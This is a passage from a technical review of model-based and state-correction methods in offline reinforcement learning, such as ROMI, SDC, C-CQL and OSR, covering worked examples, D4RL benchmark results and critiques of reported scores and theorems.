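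ROMI repeats this backward step from $s_{-1}$, for five steps in most tasks and one in Walker2d and HalfCheetah. An ordinary offline learner then trains on a mixture of the imagined and logged transitions. The learner is either CQL or BCQ, which restricts the policy to actions like those in the log. Imagined data make up 10% of each training batch in most tasks and 30% to 70% in Maze2D. ROMI itself uses no uncertainty estimate or penalty.

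### A three-step route through a maze

A robot moves one cell at a time through a maze. It earns a reward of 1 on reaching the goal, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9. In some logged journeys the robot explores the western side and turns back at cell A. In others it starts at cell B, three cells east of A, and reaches the goal in two moves, so B has a value of 0.9. No journey crosses X and Y, the two cells between A and B.

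ROMI starts at B and imagines having arrived there by moving east, three times over:

| Reverse step | Imagined transition | Value of the action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Y, east, to B | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 |
| 2 | X, east, to Y | 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.73 |
| 3 | A, east, to X | 0.9 × 0.73 = 0.66 |

The third step reaches a state in the logged data. The policy now has a route from A to the goal that no logged journey followed, and has learned which actions to take if something pushes it into X or Y.

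A forward model might instead imagine going north from A into an unlogged cell that the network wrongly values at 2. Going north would then appear to be worth 1.8, more than any real route can earn, and nothing in the data would correct the error.

Reversing time doesn't guarantee that the imagined route exists, however. If X and Y were solid wall, the log would be the same, ROMI could imagine the same three steps, and the policy would walk into the wall at A. But the false route gets a value of only 0.66, because the value comes from a logged state, so the policy would still choose a logged route from A worth 0.7.

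### What the D4RL experiments found

Wang and colleagues tested ROMI on 24 D4RL datasets, and it was the best method or close to the best on 16. To find out whether the direction was responsible, they also built a version that imagines forwards and is otherwise the same. These are average scores:

| Tasks | Learner | Learner alone | With forward imagination | With reverse imagination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
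| Maze2D (6 datasets) | BCQ | 40.6 | 32.3 | 105.0 |
| AntMaze (6 datasets) | BCQ | 20.8 | 35.8 | 42.3 |
| Runners (12 datasets) | CQL | about 64 | 56.2 | 69.2 |

Forward imagination made the learner worse in two of the three groups. Much of its loss on the runners came from Hopper medium, where it scored 1.9 and ROMI scored 72.3. On eight of the 12 runner datasets, forward and reverse imagination scored within six points of each other.

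ROMI's gain on Maze2D comes from staying at the goal as well as from better routes. The logged agent never stops moving, so a BCQ policy that reaches the goal keeps drifting in and out of the rewarded area. ROMI's policy learned to stay there, which helped raise the score from 41.1 to 139.5 on the smallest maze with sparse rewards.

ROMI did not help on every task. On the smallest AntMaze with fixed start and goal, it scored 68.7, against 75.3 for BCQ alone and 79.5 for BCQ with forward imagination. Forward imagination also beat ROMI on the medium Maze2D with sparse rewards (93.6 against 82.4), where fewer obstacles block the way to the goal. Its results on that maze varied widely between runs, however. On HalfCheetah medium, ROMI scored 49.1, almost the same as CQL alone, while MOPO scored 69.5.

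Longer rollouts helped only where the model was accurate. Scores stayed high with 20-step rollouts in most Maze2D mazes, but in the largest AntMaze with "play" data, the score fell from 37.5 with one step to 20.2 with five, 7.3 with seven and zero with ten.

Wang and colleagues measured how far the deployed policy strayed from the data, which most papers on these methods do not do. They averaged the distance from each visited state to the nearest logged state. In the small and medium Maze2D tasks, ROMI's policy stayed about as close to the data as BCQ's, while the policies trained with forward imagination strayed further and touched the walls. In the largest maze, ROMI's policy strayed about as far as the forward-imagination policies. So ROMI can add new behaviour without much extra drift, at least when nothing disturbs the agent.

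Jiang, Yao and Tan (2023) argue in *Recovering from Out-of-sample States via Inverse Dynamics in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that a ROMI policy can still drift as its errors build up. Their method, OSR, trains the policy with a model that predicts which action leads from one state to another. In their supplement, ROMI and OSR both average 69.2 across 12 locomotion datasets. ROMI did much better on Walker2d medium-replay (109.7 against 87.9) and Hopper random (30.2 against 10.3), and OSR on Hopper medium (83.1 against 72.3). Jiang and colleagues also disturbed the robots with random actions, but they did not include ROMI in that test, so the results don't show which method recovers better.

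### Predecessors that cannot occur

A forward model estimates a property of the environment, the probability $P(s'|s,a)$. A reverse model estimates something that also depends on the log. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(s\,|\,s',a) = \frac{P(s'|s,a)\,d_D(s,a)}{\sum_{\bar s}P(s'|\bar s,a)\,d_D(\bar s,a)}$$

where $d_D$ is the data distribution. An unlogged state has $d_D = 0$, so a perfect fit to the log would never produce one as a predecessor of a logged pair $(s',a)$. If the pair itself is missing from the log, the formula is zero divided by zero. The new states that ROMI imagines therefore come from the network's generalisation, and the log can't show whether they are right.

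ROMI can also go wrong when several states lead to the same one. Suppose the command "dock" brings a robot to its charger from a metre to the left or right of a pillar's centre. Each of ROMI's networks predicts a single bell curve, which here is centred on the pillar and has a standard deviation of one metre. If the pillar is a metre wide, 38% of the imagined predecessors lie inside it.

Friction can also amplify a reverse model's errors. If a joint loses half its speed at each step, each reverse step doubles the speed and any error in it, so an error of 0.01 grows to 0.32 in five steps. This may help explain the results on HalfCheetah, where the reverse model's one-step error was 1.42 on the random data and the forward model's was 0.13. Wang and colleagues suggest model error as a reason for ROMI's weak scores on that robot. In Maze2D and Hopper, the two models' errors were mostly similar.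 All these errors come from held-out logged transitions, so they don't measure accuracy on states outside the data.

Lyu, Li and Lu (2022) show how this can go wrong in *Double Check Your State Before Trusting It*. They built a square world with a danger zone in the middle, where an episode ends with a reward of −3, and logged 10,000 steps of a random policy. Because episodes end when the agent enters the zone, no logged transition starts inside it. Yet the reverse model generated many states inside the zone, and many outside the square. Training on the generated transitions that start inside the zone would teach a learner that an agent can walk out of it.

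CABI trains a forward and a reverse model and uses each to check the other. After imagining a predecessor to a state, it runs the forward model from that predecessor and keeps the transition only if the predicted state is close to the original one. In the square world, this removed the illegal and dangerous states. The check can't catch an error that both models share, such as a path through the wall in the maze example.

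A more accurate reverse model can't help the policy recover from irreversible events. If no action repairs a broken robot, an accurate model never generates a transition from a broken robot to a working one, so the policy gets no training for the broken state. An inaccurate model that generates such a transition trains the policy to attempt a repair that doesn't work.

Randomness in the environment can also make a path back to the data look safer than it is. Suppose a robot's step from a ledge returns it to a state in the data one time in ten and makes it fall the other nine, and the data contains no falls. ROMI starts from states in the data and works backwards, so every step it imagines from the ledge ends in one of those states, and the learner treats the step as safe.

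### Longer paths and paths in both directions

Recent versions use diffusion models to generate whole trajectories instead of single steps. *RTDiff*, by Yang and Wang (2025), starts from a logged state and generates the states, actions and rewards leading up to it. Because long trajectories tend to become unrealistic, it cuts each one at the first state whose distance from clusters of logged states exceeds a threshold. The imagined paths back to the data therefore start fairly close to it.

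Yang and Wang argue that overrating a path from an unknown state to a known one does no harm, since an agent that starts in a known state will not pass through the unknown one. That holds for an agent that stays in states the data covers, but an agent that has been pushed out of them is already in an unknown state, where a wrong path determines what it does next. The argument therefore shows that reverse data are fairly safe to add, but it doesn't show that they teach a correct recovery.

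In *BiTrajDiff*, Qing, Chi and colleagues (2025) report another limitation. They made a dataset of trajectories that each stayed within one of two rooms joined by a door. Trajectories generated in a single direction, including RTDiff's, rarely went through the door. BiTrajDiff generates a past and a future separately for the same logged state and joins them there, so a trajectory can start in the left room and end in the right one. It then discards the trajectories that look least like the data and keeps those with the highest predicted rewards. Without these filters, training became highly unstable.

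In their tests, the backward half alone consistently beat the forward half, and using both was best. On nine runner datasets, with an offline learner called IQL, the reversal-only method RTDiff raised the average score from 79.1 without added data to 80.4, while a method that generates single transitions in no particular direction reached 82.2 and BiTrajDiff reached 85.5.

*In-Distribution Imagination for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) returns to forward imagination with a better stopping rule. It compares each imagined trajectory with its nearest neighbours among the logged ones and stops the rollout when it moves away from them. This comparison predicted failed rollouts substantially better than the uncertainty of single transitions did. The method keeps imagined trajectories near the data but doesn't generate paths back to it.

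### Reverse augmentation for imitation

In offline imitation learning, the learner has a few expert demonstrations and a larger log of other behaviour, but no rewards. Forward imagination is hard to use here because nothing indicates which action is good in a state the expert never visited. A reverse path ends at a state the expert did visit, so the actions along it can be treated as good.

Shao, Shi and colleagues (2024) build on this in *Offline Imitation Learning with Model-based Reverse Augmentation*. Their method, SRA, gives expert transitions a reward of 1 and all others 0, then trains IQL on the demonstrations, the log and imagined five-step paths. At first these paths end only in expert states. As training goes on, SRA also lets them end in states where the policy's action distribution is at least as concentrated as its average in expert states, so the paths start further out. It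 also samples low-confidence states more often.

With five expert trajectories, SRA averaged about 141 over six Maze2D tasks, against 117 for ROMI and 86 for the same learner without imagined data. In the largest maze with sparse rewards, the gradual expansion raised the score from 92 to 150. Shao and colleagues also mapped the return from starting points all over the maze, and the policy reached the goal from nearly all of them. These results are more direct evidence of recovery than an ordinary score, although the larger dataset of trajectories to random goals already covers many places the expert never went.

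The gains were smaller on running robots and depended on the learning algorithm. With TD3+BC in place of IQL, adding SRA's data cut the HalfCheetah medium score from 43.2 to 1.3 and a four-legged robot's score from 90.4 to 42.0.

### COCOA: a way back used as an input

*RAD* (2025) points out that any data generated before deployment can't guide an agent that lands in a region those data don't reach. RAD instead looks up nearby states from high-return trajectories while the agent is running, and plans towards them. COCOA, from Song, Lee and Kim's *Compositional Conservatism* (2024), also works out a link to the data for each state as it comes up.

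COCOA starts from logged states and runs a reverse model while repeating roughly the same action, so that the path moves steadily away from the data. Read forwards, each path leads back. COCOA trains an "anchor-seeking" policy to imitate those returning actions. Given any state $s$, it then uses this policy and a forward model to imagine a few steps towards the data, and calls the state where it arrives the anchor, $\tilde s$. The main policy receives the anchor and the difference instead of the state itself:

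$$\pi(s) = \text{MLP}\big(\varphi_1(s-\tilde s)\cdot\varphi_2(\tilde s)\big)$$

where $\varphi_1$, $\varphi_2$ and the final MLP are networks. Suppose the data cover positions 0 to 5 and the agent is at 7. The anchor might be 5 and the difference 2. The network has never seen position 7, but it may have seen 5 as an anchor and 2 as a difference, and only the combination is new.

Adding COCOA to four offline methods raised their average scores on the runners by between 0.3 and 4.2 points. It improved CQL on 10 of 12 datasets but IQL on only three of nine, and it lowered MOPO's score on Hopper medium from 62.8 to 39.5. CQL averaged 61.6 on its own, 64.0 with the anchor-seeking policy, and 48.4 with a simpler way of choosing anchors. The simpler method considered only 30 candidate anchors at a time, so it was a weak baseline.

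The anchor-seeking policy learns which actions lead back to the data, but COCOA never takes those actions in the environment. It uses them only to determine the input to the main policy, which can still move further from the data.

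## SDC: training on perturbed states to return to the data

State deviation correction (SDC) trains the deployed policy itself to take actions that return it to the data, whereas COCOA uses such actions only to prepare the policy's input. Zhang and colleagues add a little random noise to logged states, then train the policy to move from each noisy state to where the behaviour policy would have gone from the original one.

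### One training step

SDC learns two models from the logged data. The dynamics model $\hat P(s'|s,a)$ is an ensemble of networks, each of which outputs a Gaussian distribution over the next state. The transition model $U(s'|s)$ is a variational autoencoder that takes only a state as input and generates next states the behaviour policy might have reached from it.

For each logged state $s$, training goes through five steps:

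1. Add noise to get $\hat s = s + \beta\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is standard Gaussian noise and $\beta$ is a small constant.
2. Let the policy choose an action in $\hat s$.
3. Use the dynamics model to predict the next state $\hat s'$.
4. Use the transition model on the original state $s$ to generate a next state $\bar s'$.
5. Adjust the policy so that $\hat s'$ moves closer to $\bar s'$.

In the last step, the gradient passes back through the dynamics model to the policy, while both models stay fixed. ROMI adds imagined transitions to the data it learns values from, but SDC uses its model only to update the policy. A model error can therefore lead the policy to learn a wrong action but can't directly inflate a value estimate. SDC also predicts only one step ahead, where Zhang and colleagues expect the model to be accurate.

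### Maximum mean discrepancy

SDC measures the distance between the two sets of next states by their maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For $n$ samples $x_i$ from the dynamics model and $m$ samples $y_j$ from the transition model,

$$\text{MMD}^2(x,y) = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,i'}k(x_i,x_{i'}) - \frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,y_j) + \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{j,j'}k(y_j,y_{j'})$$

The kernel $k$ measures how similar two points are. SDC uses a Gaussian kernel, usually written $k(x,y)=e^{-\|x-y\|^2/2\sigma^2}$, which equals 1 for identical points and approaches 0 for distant ones. The first and last terms average the similarity within each set, and the middle term averages it between the two sets. SDC draws four samples from each model.

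MMD works better than distance to the average next state when the logged next states form separate clusters. Suppose half of them lie far to the left and half far to the right. A policy that always lands on the left gets a squared MMD of 0.5, while one that always lands in the empty middle gets 1.5. The squared distance to the average next state would be smallest for the policy that lands in the middle.

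However, MMD provides only a weak gradient when the two sets are far apart. If each set sits at a single point and the points are $d$ apart, the MMD is about $d/\sigma$ when $d$ is small, and the squared MMD levels off at 2 when $d$ is large. The gradient of the squared MMD is about 450 times smaller at $d=4\sigma$ than at $d=\sigma$. The noise therefore has to be small enough for the policy's next state to land within a few kernel widths of the target.

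### The objective

SDC looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\pi(\cdot|s)}[Q(s,a)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D}\Big[\text{MMD}\big(\hat P(\cdot|\hat s,\pi(\cdot|\hat s)),\,U(\cdot|s)\big)\Big]\le\eta$$

with the threshold $\eta$ set to 0.05. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) supplies the Q-function. The algorithm enforces the limit with a multiplier on the MMD term, which rises while the average distance exceeds $\eta$ and falls when it drops below.

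The objective uses the Q-function to train the policy in logged states and the distance to train it in perturbed states. It therefore rewards the policy in perturbed states only for returning to the data.

A threshold of 0.05 is strict for an estimate based on only four samples from each model. Even if the two models generated identical distributions, the formula would give a positive distance, because its first and last terms include each sample's perfect similarity to itself. The expected squared MMD would then be $(1-\mu)/2$, where $\mu$ is the average similarity of two independent samples. If $\mu$ is 0.9, the MMD is around 0.2, four times the threshold. The policy can meet the limit only if the samples lie very close together compared with the kernel width.

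The limit applies to an average over logged states, so it can also miss a large change in a few of them. In the earlier example of a fork, the behaviour policy goes left 5% of the time and the new policy always goes left. If the two sides are many kernel widths apart, the MMD at the fork is about 1.3. In a log of 100-step episodes, the fork accounts for 1% of the states, so it adds only 0.013 to the average. On the left, the new policy acts as the behaviour policy did, so the states there add almost nothing. *Variational OOD State Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) accurately describes SDC as aligning the new policy's transitions with those of the behaviour policy, but this doesn't align how often the two policies visit each state. OptiDICE penalises differences in those visit frequencies.

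### A policy that starts 0.1 off the line

Suppose an agent moves in a plane, and each step adds its action, a velocity, to its position. All the logged trajectories run along the line $y=0$ with the action $(1,0)$. After deployment, the agent starts at $(0,\,0.1)$.

A policy that imitates the log repeats the action $(1,0)$, so it reaches $(1,\,0.1)$, then $(2,\,0.1)$, and never returns to the line. The behaviour policy would have taken the same actions, so a penalty on unusual actions does not correct the deviation.

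SDC trains on this situation whenever the noise moves the logged state $(0,0)$ to $(0,\,0.1)$. From the original state, the transition model predicts $(1,0)$. From the perturbed state, the dynamics model predicts $(1,\,0.1)$ if the policy chooses $(1,0)$, and $(1,0)$ if it chooses $(1,-0.1)$. The distance between the two models' predictions is smallest for the second action, so training pulls the policy towards $(1,-0.1)$, which returns the agent to the line in one step.

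The difference grows if something keeps pushing the agent. If a steady wind adds 0.01 to $y$ at each step, the imitating policy reaches $y=0.2$ after ten steps, while the SDC policy cancels each push on the next step and stays at 0.01.

The example assumes that the dynamics model accurately predicts the effect of $(1,-0.1)$. A log that contains only the action $(1,0)$ has no information about sideways movement, so a model trained on it could predict anything for $(1,-0.1)$. SDC can learn a correction from logged journeys that never needed one, but only if their actions vary somewhat.

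The pull also weakens when the logged journeys are spread out. Suppose they run parallel to the line, at heights that follow a bell curve centred on the line with standard deviation $\tau$. A state at height $y$ could be a perturbed copy of many logged states, whose average height is $\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\beta^2}\,y$. The policy that minimises the squared distance therefore corrects a fraction $\frac{\beta^2}{\tau^2+\beta^2}$ of the offset at each step. With $\tau=0.1$, this fraction is half when $\beta=0.1$ and about 1% when $\beta=0.01$. In the second case, an agent at $y=0.3$, three standard deviations out, moves back by only 0.003 per step. SDC learns to undo noise of the size it trained on, which is a weaker goal than returning to the densest part of the data. Two later methods, SCAS and DASP, choose their targets differently.

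### The GridWorld test

Zhang and colleagues first tested SDC in a small continuous world that resembles this example. The agent moves on a square map that runs from −1 to 1 in both directions, and its action is again its velocity. It starts on the left and has to get past an obstacle to reach a goal. The reward is −0.1 per step and 100 for reaching the goal, which ends the episode.

The dataset contains all the experience a soft actor-critic agent collected while learning the task. The episodes in it all started at $y=0.8$ or lower, whereas the test episodes started between 0.8 and 0.9. Over five runs per method, SDC scored far higher than CQL and BEAR, which followed the behaviour policy's usual actions from the new starting points and failed to complete the task. BEAR is an earlier method that uses MMD to keep the policy's actions, rather than its next states, close to the data.

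This is direct evidence that SDC can correct a displacement. But the displacement was at most 5% of the map's width and always in the same direction, and the dynamics were about as easy to learn as possible. Only the starting positions were restricted, so the log may include some higher positions that the agent reached while exploring. The noise also had to suit the task, since SDC failed with too little and did worse with too much.

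### Results on D4RL

SDC learns its Q-function with CQL, so CQL is the natural baseline. Each cell in this table gives CQL's score and then SDC's, as Zhang and colleagues report them. The SDC scores are averages over four runs.

| Log | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 35.4 / 36.2 | 10.8 / 10.6 | 7.0 / 14.3 |
| Medium | 44.4 / 47.1 | 58.0 / 91.3 | 79.2 / 81.1 |
| Medium-replay | 46.2 / 47.3 | 48.6 / 48.2 | 26.7 / 30.3 |
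| Medium-expert | 62.4 / 101.3 | 111.0 / 112.9 | 98.7 / 105.3 |
| Expert | 104.8 / 106.6 | 109.9 / 112.6 | 153.9 / 108.3 |

Without the expert logs, SDC averages 60.5 and CQL averages 52.4. Hopper medium and HalfCheetah medium-expert account for about three-quarters of that lead. On most of the other logs, the two methods score within a few points of each other.

SDC's gain on Hopper medium depends on which CQL score is right. Kidambi and colleagues, who took their CQL scores from the CQL paper, list 86.6 instead of the SDC paper's 58.0, which cuts the gain from 33 points to 5. Nine of their 12 CQL scores match the SDC paper's exactly, so Zhang and colleagues probably also copied theirs, perhaps from another version of the CQL paper. If so, their table doesn't compare two runs of the same code with and without the correction. Kidambi and colleagues also list 32.6 for CQL on Walker2d medium-replay,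 which is higher than SDC's 30.3.

The SDC paper's most striking loss is on Walker2d medium-replay, where it lists 92.5 for MOPO, a method that subtracts a penalty for model uncertainty. That score is almost certainly a copying error. One version of *MOPO* reports 39.0 on this dataset, and another reports 42.7 there and 92.5 on Hopper medium-replay. The SDC paper swaps MOPO's Hopper and Walker2d scores throughout. With the scores corrected, SDC trails MOPO by about 10 points instead of 62 on Walker2d medium-replay, but by 44 on Hopper medium-replay, where the published table shows SDC narrowly ahead. MOPO also leads on HalfCheetah medium-replay, with 54.0 against 47.3.

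The paper also gives five other methods the same scores on Walker2d medium-expert as on medium-replay. BRAC-v, for example, gets 0.9 on both, although Kidambi and colleagues list its medium-expert score as 81.6.

MOPO beats SDC on all three medium-replay logs, plausibly because their varied data make a dynamics model accurate over a wider region. MOPO uses its model to look for new behaviour in that region, while SDC uses its model only to return to where the behaviour policy would have gone. MOReL, which Zhang and colleagues left out of their comparison, averaged 64.4 on the 12 logs, compared with SDC's 60.5.

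### Logs that are mostly random

Zhang and colleagues also mixed expert and random data in different proportions, always with a million transitions in total. They had to train CQL themselves on these new datasets, so the comparison is more reliable. The table again gives CQL's score first, then SDC's.

| Share of random data | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67.8 / 88.4 | 111.2 / 112.8 | 88.3 / 88.8 |
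| 60% | 44.5 / 90.9 | 111.0 / 111.6 | 81.5 / 65.9 |
| 70% | 46.7 / 85.2 | 110.4 / 112.0 | 48.3 / 85.5 |
| 80% | 42.6 / 88.4 | 110.8 / 112.3 | 50.5 / 49.8 |
| 90% | 34.7 / 70.2 | 102.2 / 108.5 | 17.6 / 26.8 |

On HalfCheetah, SDC outscores CQL by at least 20 points at every proportion of random data. With 90% random data, SDC scores 70.2 and CQL scores 34.7. On Hopper, both methods stay close to the expert's level, and SDC leads by more than two points only in the last row.

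The Walker2d results are erratic. CQL wins clearly at 60% and by less than a point at 80%. SDC's score rises from 65.9 to 85.5 as the share of expert data falls from 40% to 30%. Having less expert data is unlikely to explain that rise, so the variation between runs is probably larger than the reported error margins of about five points suggest.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the gains to the policy staying close to the dataset support. But in these logs the support includes everything the random policy did, and the distance term doesn't distinguish a random state from an expert one. That distinction has to come from the Q-function, which both methods learn with CQL. The robots also weren't disturbed during these tests. The HalfCheetah result is strong evidence that the extra term helps with poor data, but weak evidence that it helps by correcting deviations.

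### When returning is not the best move

Jiang, Yao and Tan (2023), in *Contextual Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, object that returning to the data has not been shown to be the best action in a perturbed state. In the plane example, suppose there is a reward at $(1,\,0.1)$, just above the logged line. An agent at $(0,\,0.1)$ would collect it by continuing straight ahead, but SDC pulls the agent back to the line, so it misses the reward. Jiang and colleagues, who also developed OSR, add that SDC's separate constraint introduces another setting to tune.

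An initial "aggressive" version of SDC minimises the distance to the target minus the reward for the next step, so the result depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying all the rewards by ten would not change the best policy in an ordinary Markov decision process, but it would make the aggressive version more likely to stay away from the data.

Their own method, C-CQL, builds the correction into the Q-function instead. It trains an inverse dynamics model, which predicts the action that links a given state to a given next state:

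$$I(a|s,s') = \frac{\pi_D(a|s)\,P(s'|s,a)}{\sum_{\bar a}\pi_D(\bar a|s)\,P(s'|s,\bar a)}$$

Here $\pi_D$ is the behaviour policy. C-CQL adds perturbed copies of the logged states to the data but keeps the original next states. For each state, perturbed or not, it uses the inverse model to find an action that leads to the logged next state. It then raises the Q-value of that action and lowers the Q-values of the actions the current policy is likely to choose. At $(0,\,0.1)$, a good inverse model gives $(1,-0.1)$, the same correction as SDC.

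On unperturbed states, this reduces to ordinary CQL. To see why, average the inverse model over the next states that the behaviour policy reaches. The denominator is the probability of reaching each $s'$, so it cancels and leaves

$$\sum_{s'}\pi_D(a|s)\,P(s'|s,a) = \pi_D(a|s)$$

Raising the Q-values of the inverse model's actions is then the same as raising those of logged actions, as CQL does. C-CQL therefore needs only one weight for both purposes and no forward dynamics model.

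Jiang and colleagues also present a theorem that, in perturbed states, matching the inverse model's actions is approximately equivalent to the aggressive version of SDC. This seems doubtful in general, because changing the reward function can change the best compromise between distance and reward in the aggressive version, but it doesn't change which actions best match the inverse model.

Reward still affects the policy through the Q-function, which the policy maximises in perturbed states as well as logged ones. In perturbed states, the Q-function generalises from the rewards in nearby logged states. If rewards rise steadily towards $y=0.1$, C-CQL may learn that staying off the line gives a higher return. If the reward exists only at $(1,\,0.1)$, the log contains no trace of it, so no offline method could detect it.

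### How C-CQL compares with SDC

C-CQL averaged 79.6 over the 15 D4RL datasets, compared with 70.2 for SDC and 66.5 for CQL. Nearly four-fifths of its lead over SDC comes from Hopper medium-replay (101.2 against 48.2) and Walker2d medium-replay (87.8 against 30.3). Jiang and colleagues copied the SDC scores from the 2022 paper, along with the swapped MOPO scores, so newer dataset versions or better tuning may explain part of the gap. SDC scored slightly higher on HalfCheetah medium-expert (101.3 against 99.1).

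They then took policies trained on the medium-expert logs and ran them with noise added to their observations. They used three levels of noise, from about 0.001 up to between 0.05 and 0.1. These are the scores without noise and at the highest level:

| Robot | CQL | SDC | C-CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 62.4 → 42.1 | 101.3 → 83.3 | 99.1 → 79.8 |
| Walker2d | 98.7 → 52.0 | 105.3 → 95.6 | 112.9 → 106.7 |
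| Hopper | 111.0 → 74.5 | 112.9 → 74.3 | 113.2 → 71.0 |

On Walker2d, CQL lost nearly half its score, while SDC lost 9% and C-CQL 6%. On HalfCheetah, SDC did better than C-CQL at all three levels. On Hopper, neither SDC nor C-CQL helped at the highest level, where all three methods lost about a third of their scores.

Observation noise is a different problem from state deviation because it changes the reading but not the robot's actual state. In the plane example, an agent on the line that reads its height as 0.1 would take SDC's corrective action and move to $y=-0.1$, while an imitating policy would stay on the line. The error doesn't build up, because the next reading is centred on the agent's new position. SDC's good scores on Walker2d and HalfCheetah therefore show that it tolerates faulty readings, but a test of recovery would have to move the robot itself.

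## OSR: learning which action leads back

OSR (out-of-sample state recovery) has the same aim as SDC but doesn't need a forward dynamics model. Jiang and colleagues train the policy to imitate an inverse dynamics model of the kind they used in C-CQL.

### Predicting the action instead of the next state

SDC has to predict the whole next state, which is 17 numbers for HalfCheetah and many thousands for a robot with camera input. Jiang and colleagues argue that an accurate forward model isn't always practical in complicated settings. An inverse model takes the current and next states as input but outputs only the action, which is six numbers for HalfCheetah.

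Researchers have long used inverse models to fill in missing actions. In *Behavioral Cloning from Observation* (2018), an agent learns an inverse model from its own experience, then uses it to infer the actions in recordings that show only an expert's states. In *On the Sample Efficiency of Inverse Dynamics Models for Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning* (2026), Morin, Byeon and colleagues argue that an inverse model needs fewer examples than a policy because the relationship it learns tends to be simpler and less random. This supports OSR only indirectly, because the paper compares inverse models with policies, while OSR's alternative is a forward model.

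Knowing the next state removes some of the uncertainty about which action led there. But an agent that uses an inverse model after deployment must predict that state, and *When does predictive inverse dynamics outperform behavior cloning?* (2026) shows that the prediction introduces bias. OSR avoids this bias by using the inverse model only in training, when the next state is in the logged data. The deployed policy takes only the current state as input.

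### How OSR trains the policy

For each logged transition $(s,a,r,s')$, OSR perturbs $s$ with noise of scale $\beta$, as SDC does, and leaves $a$, $r$ and $s'$ unchanged. It then trains on a mixture of the original and perturbed transitions. Below, $\tilde s$ stands for either an original or a perturbed state.

OSR trains a conditional variational autoencoder to predict $a$ from $\tilde s$ and $s'$. Its target is the same distribution $I(a|s,s')$ as in C-CQL. By Bayes' rule, that distribution depends on the forward dynamics $P$, but fitting the network doesn't require estimating $P$. *Augmenting Offline Reinforcement Learning with State-only Interactions* (2024) describes conditional variational autoencoders as generally harder to train than plain networks.

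The policy maximises a Q-function learned with CQL, minus a penalty proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tilde s,s'}\Big[D_{KL}\big(I(\cdot|\tilde s,s')\,\|\,\pi(\cdot|\tilde s)\big)\Big]$$

This Kullback–Leibler divergence is large when the policy gives little probability to actions that are likely under the inverse model. It has a simple closed form because both distributions are Gaussian.

A variant, OSR-v, applies the inverse model to the Q-function instead. Like C-CQL, it raises the Q-values of the inverse model's actions and lowers those of the policy's actions.

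### The wrong label

In the plane example from the last section, a logged agent at $(0,0)$ takes the action $(1,0)$ and reaches $(1,0)$. OSR's perturbed copy might start at $(0,\,0.1)$, but it keeps the action $(1,0)$, which would take the agent to $(1,\,0.1)$. From $(0,\,0.1)$, the action that leads to $(1,0)$ is $(1,-0.1)$.

Whether the inverse model learns the correct action anyway depends on how much the log varies. Suppose the logged heights have standard deviation $\tau$, the logged sideways velocities have standard deviation $\sigma$, and both follow independent bell curves centred on zero. A model that fits the perturbed copies perfectly would then choose this sideways velocity to get from height 0.1 to height 0:

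$$\frac{-0.1}{1+\beta^2/\sigma^2+\beta^2/\tau^2}$$

With $\beta=0.1$ and $\sigma=\tau=1$, the fitted model outputs −0.098, which is almost exactly right. With $\sigma=\tau=0.1$, it outputs −0.033, and including the unperturbed half of the training data, whose labels are correct, improves this to about −0.065. If the log contains no sideways movement, every label is zero, so the model outputs zero. It also outputs zero if every logged state lies on the line, because the next height alone determines the action and the model learns to ignore the current height. The model therefore predicts the action that leads back only if both the logged states and the logged actions vary by more than the noise.

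Even an inverse model that finds the way back doesn't pass it on to the policy. The policy can't see the next state, so it learns the average of the inverse model's answers over all the next states that accompany $\tilde s$ in the training data. If $p$ is the distribution of the mixed data and the model fits it perfectly, that average is

$$\sum_{s'} p(s'|\tilde s)\,p(a|\tilde s,s') = p(a|\tilde s)$$

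The next state cancels, leaving the distribution of logged actions paired with $\tilde s$. A policy would learn exactly this distribution by imitating the logged actions with noise added to the states. The same cancellation reduces OSR-v to CQL trained on noisy states.

In the plane example, the policy learns $(1,0)$ at height 0.1 and moves parallel to the line forever. If the behaviour policy had sometimes strayed to that height and steered back, the learned policy would steer back too, though the noise would slightly blur its action. Without such data, OSR only smooths the policy, so it acts in an unfamiliar state much as it does in nearby logged states. This can still help a robot whose gait settles down by itself after a disturbance.

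One remedy is to fit the inverse model only to unperturbed transitions, then apply it to the perturbed ones. If it extrapolates correctly, it gives $(1,-0.1)$ in the example, and the policy gets the same partial correction as in SDC. *Back to the Manifold* (2022) avoids copied labels by estimating the density of the training data and computing actions that lead toward higher density.

### What the theorem covers

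Theorem 1 in the OSR paper concerns a logged state $s$ and an unlogged state $\hat s$ close to it. With $P(\cdot|s,\pi)$ as the distribution of next states that policy $\pi$ reaches from $s$, the theorem states that the same policy solves both of these problems:

$$\min_\pi D_{KL}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P(\cdot|s,\pi_D)}\big[I(\cdot|\hat s,s')\big]\,\Big\|\,\pi(\cdot|\hat s)\Big)\iff\min_\pi D_{KL}\Big(P(\cdot|s,\pi_D)\,\Big\|\,P(\cdot|\hat s,\pi)\Big)$$

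The left side is OSR's penalty. The right side is a distance between the next states the policy reaches from $\hat s$ and those the behaviour policy reaches from $s$. SDC also trains the policy to match these next states, but with a different measure of distance.

The theorem assumes that the new policy gives every action at least some minimum probability, which is true of a Gaussian policy on a bounded range of actions but not of a deterministic one. It also assumes that the distribution of next states under the behaviour policy is positive everywhere and changes very little between $s$ and $\hat s$. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a real behaviour policy may be more sensitive to disturbances than this.

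This assumption removes most of the problem OSR is meant to solve. If the behaviour policy reaches almost the same next states from $\hat s$ as from $s$, it already recovers, so imitating it is enough. In the plane example, the policy reaches $(1,\,0.1)$ from one state and $(1,0)$ from the other, so the assumption fails.

The theorem also doesn't cover the label problem, because its proof uses the exact inverse model from Bayes' rule. That model contains $\pi_D(a|\hat s)$, the behaviour policy's actual action probabilities in the unlogged state, whereas OSR fits its network to actions taken in other states.

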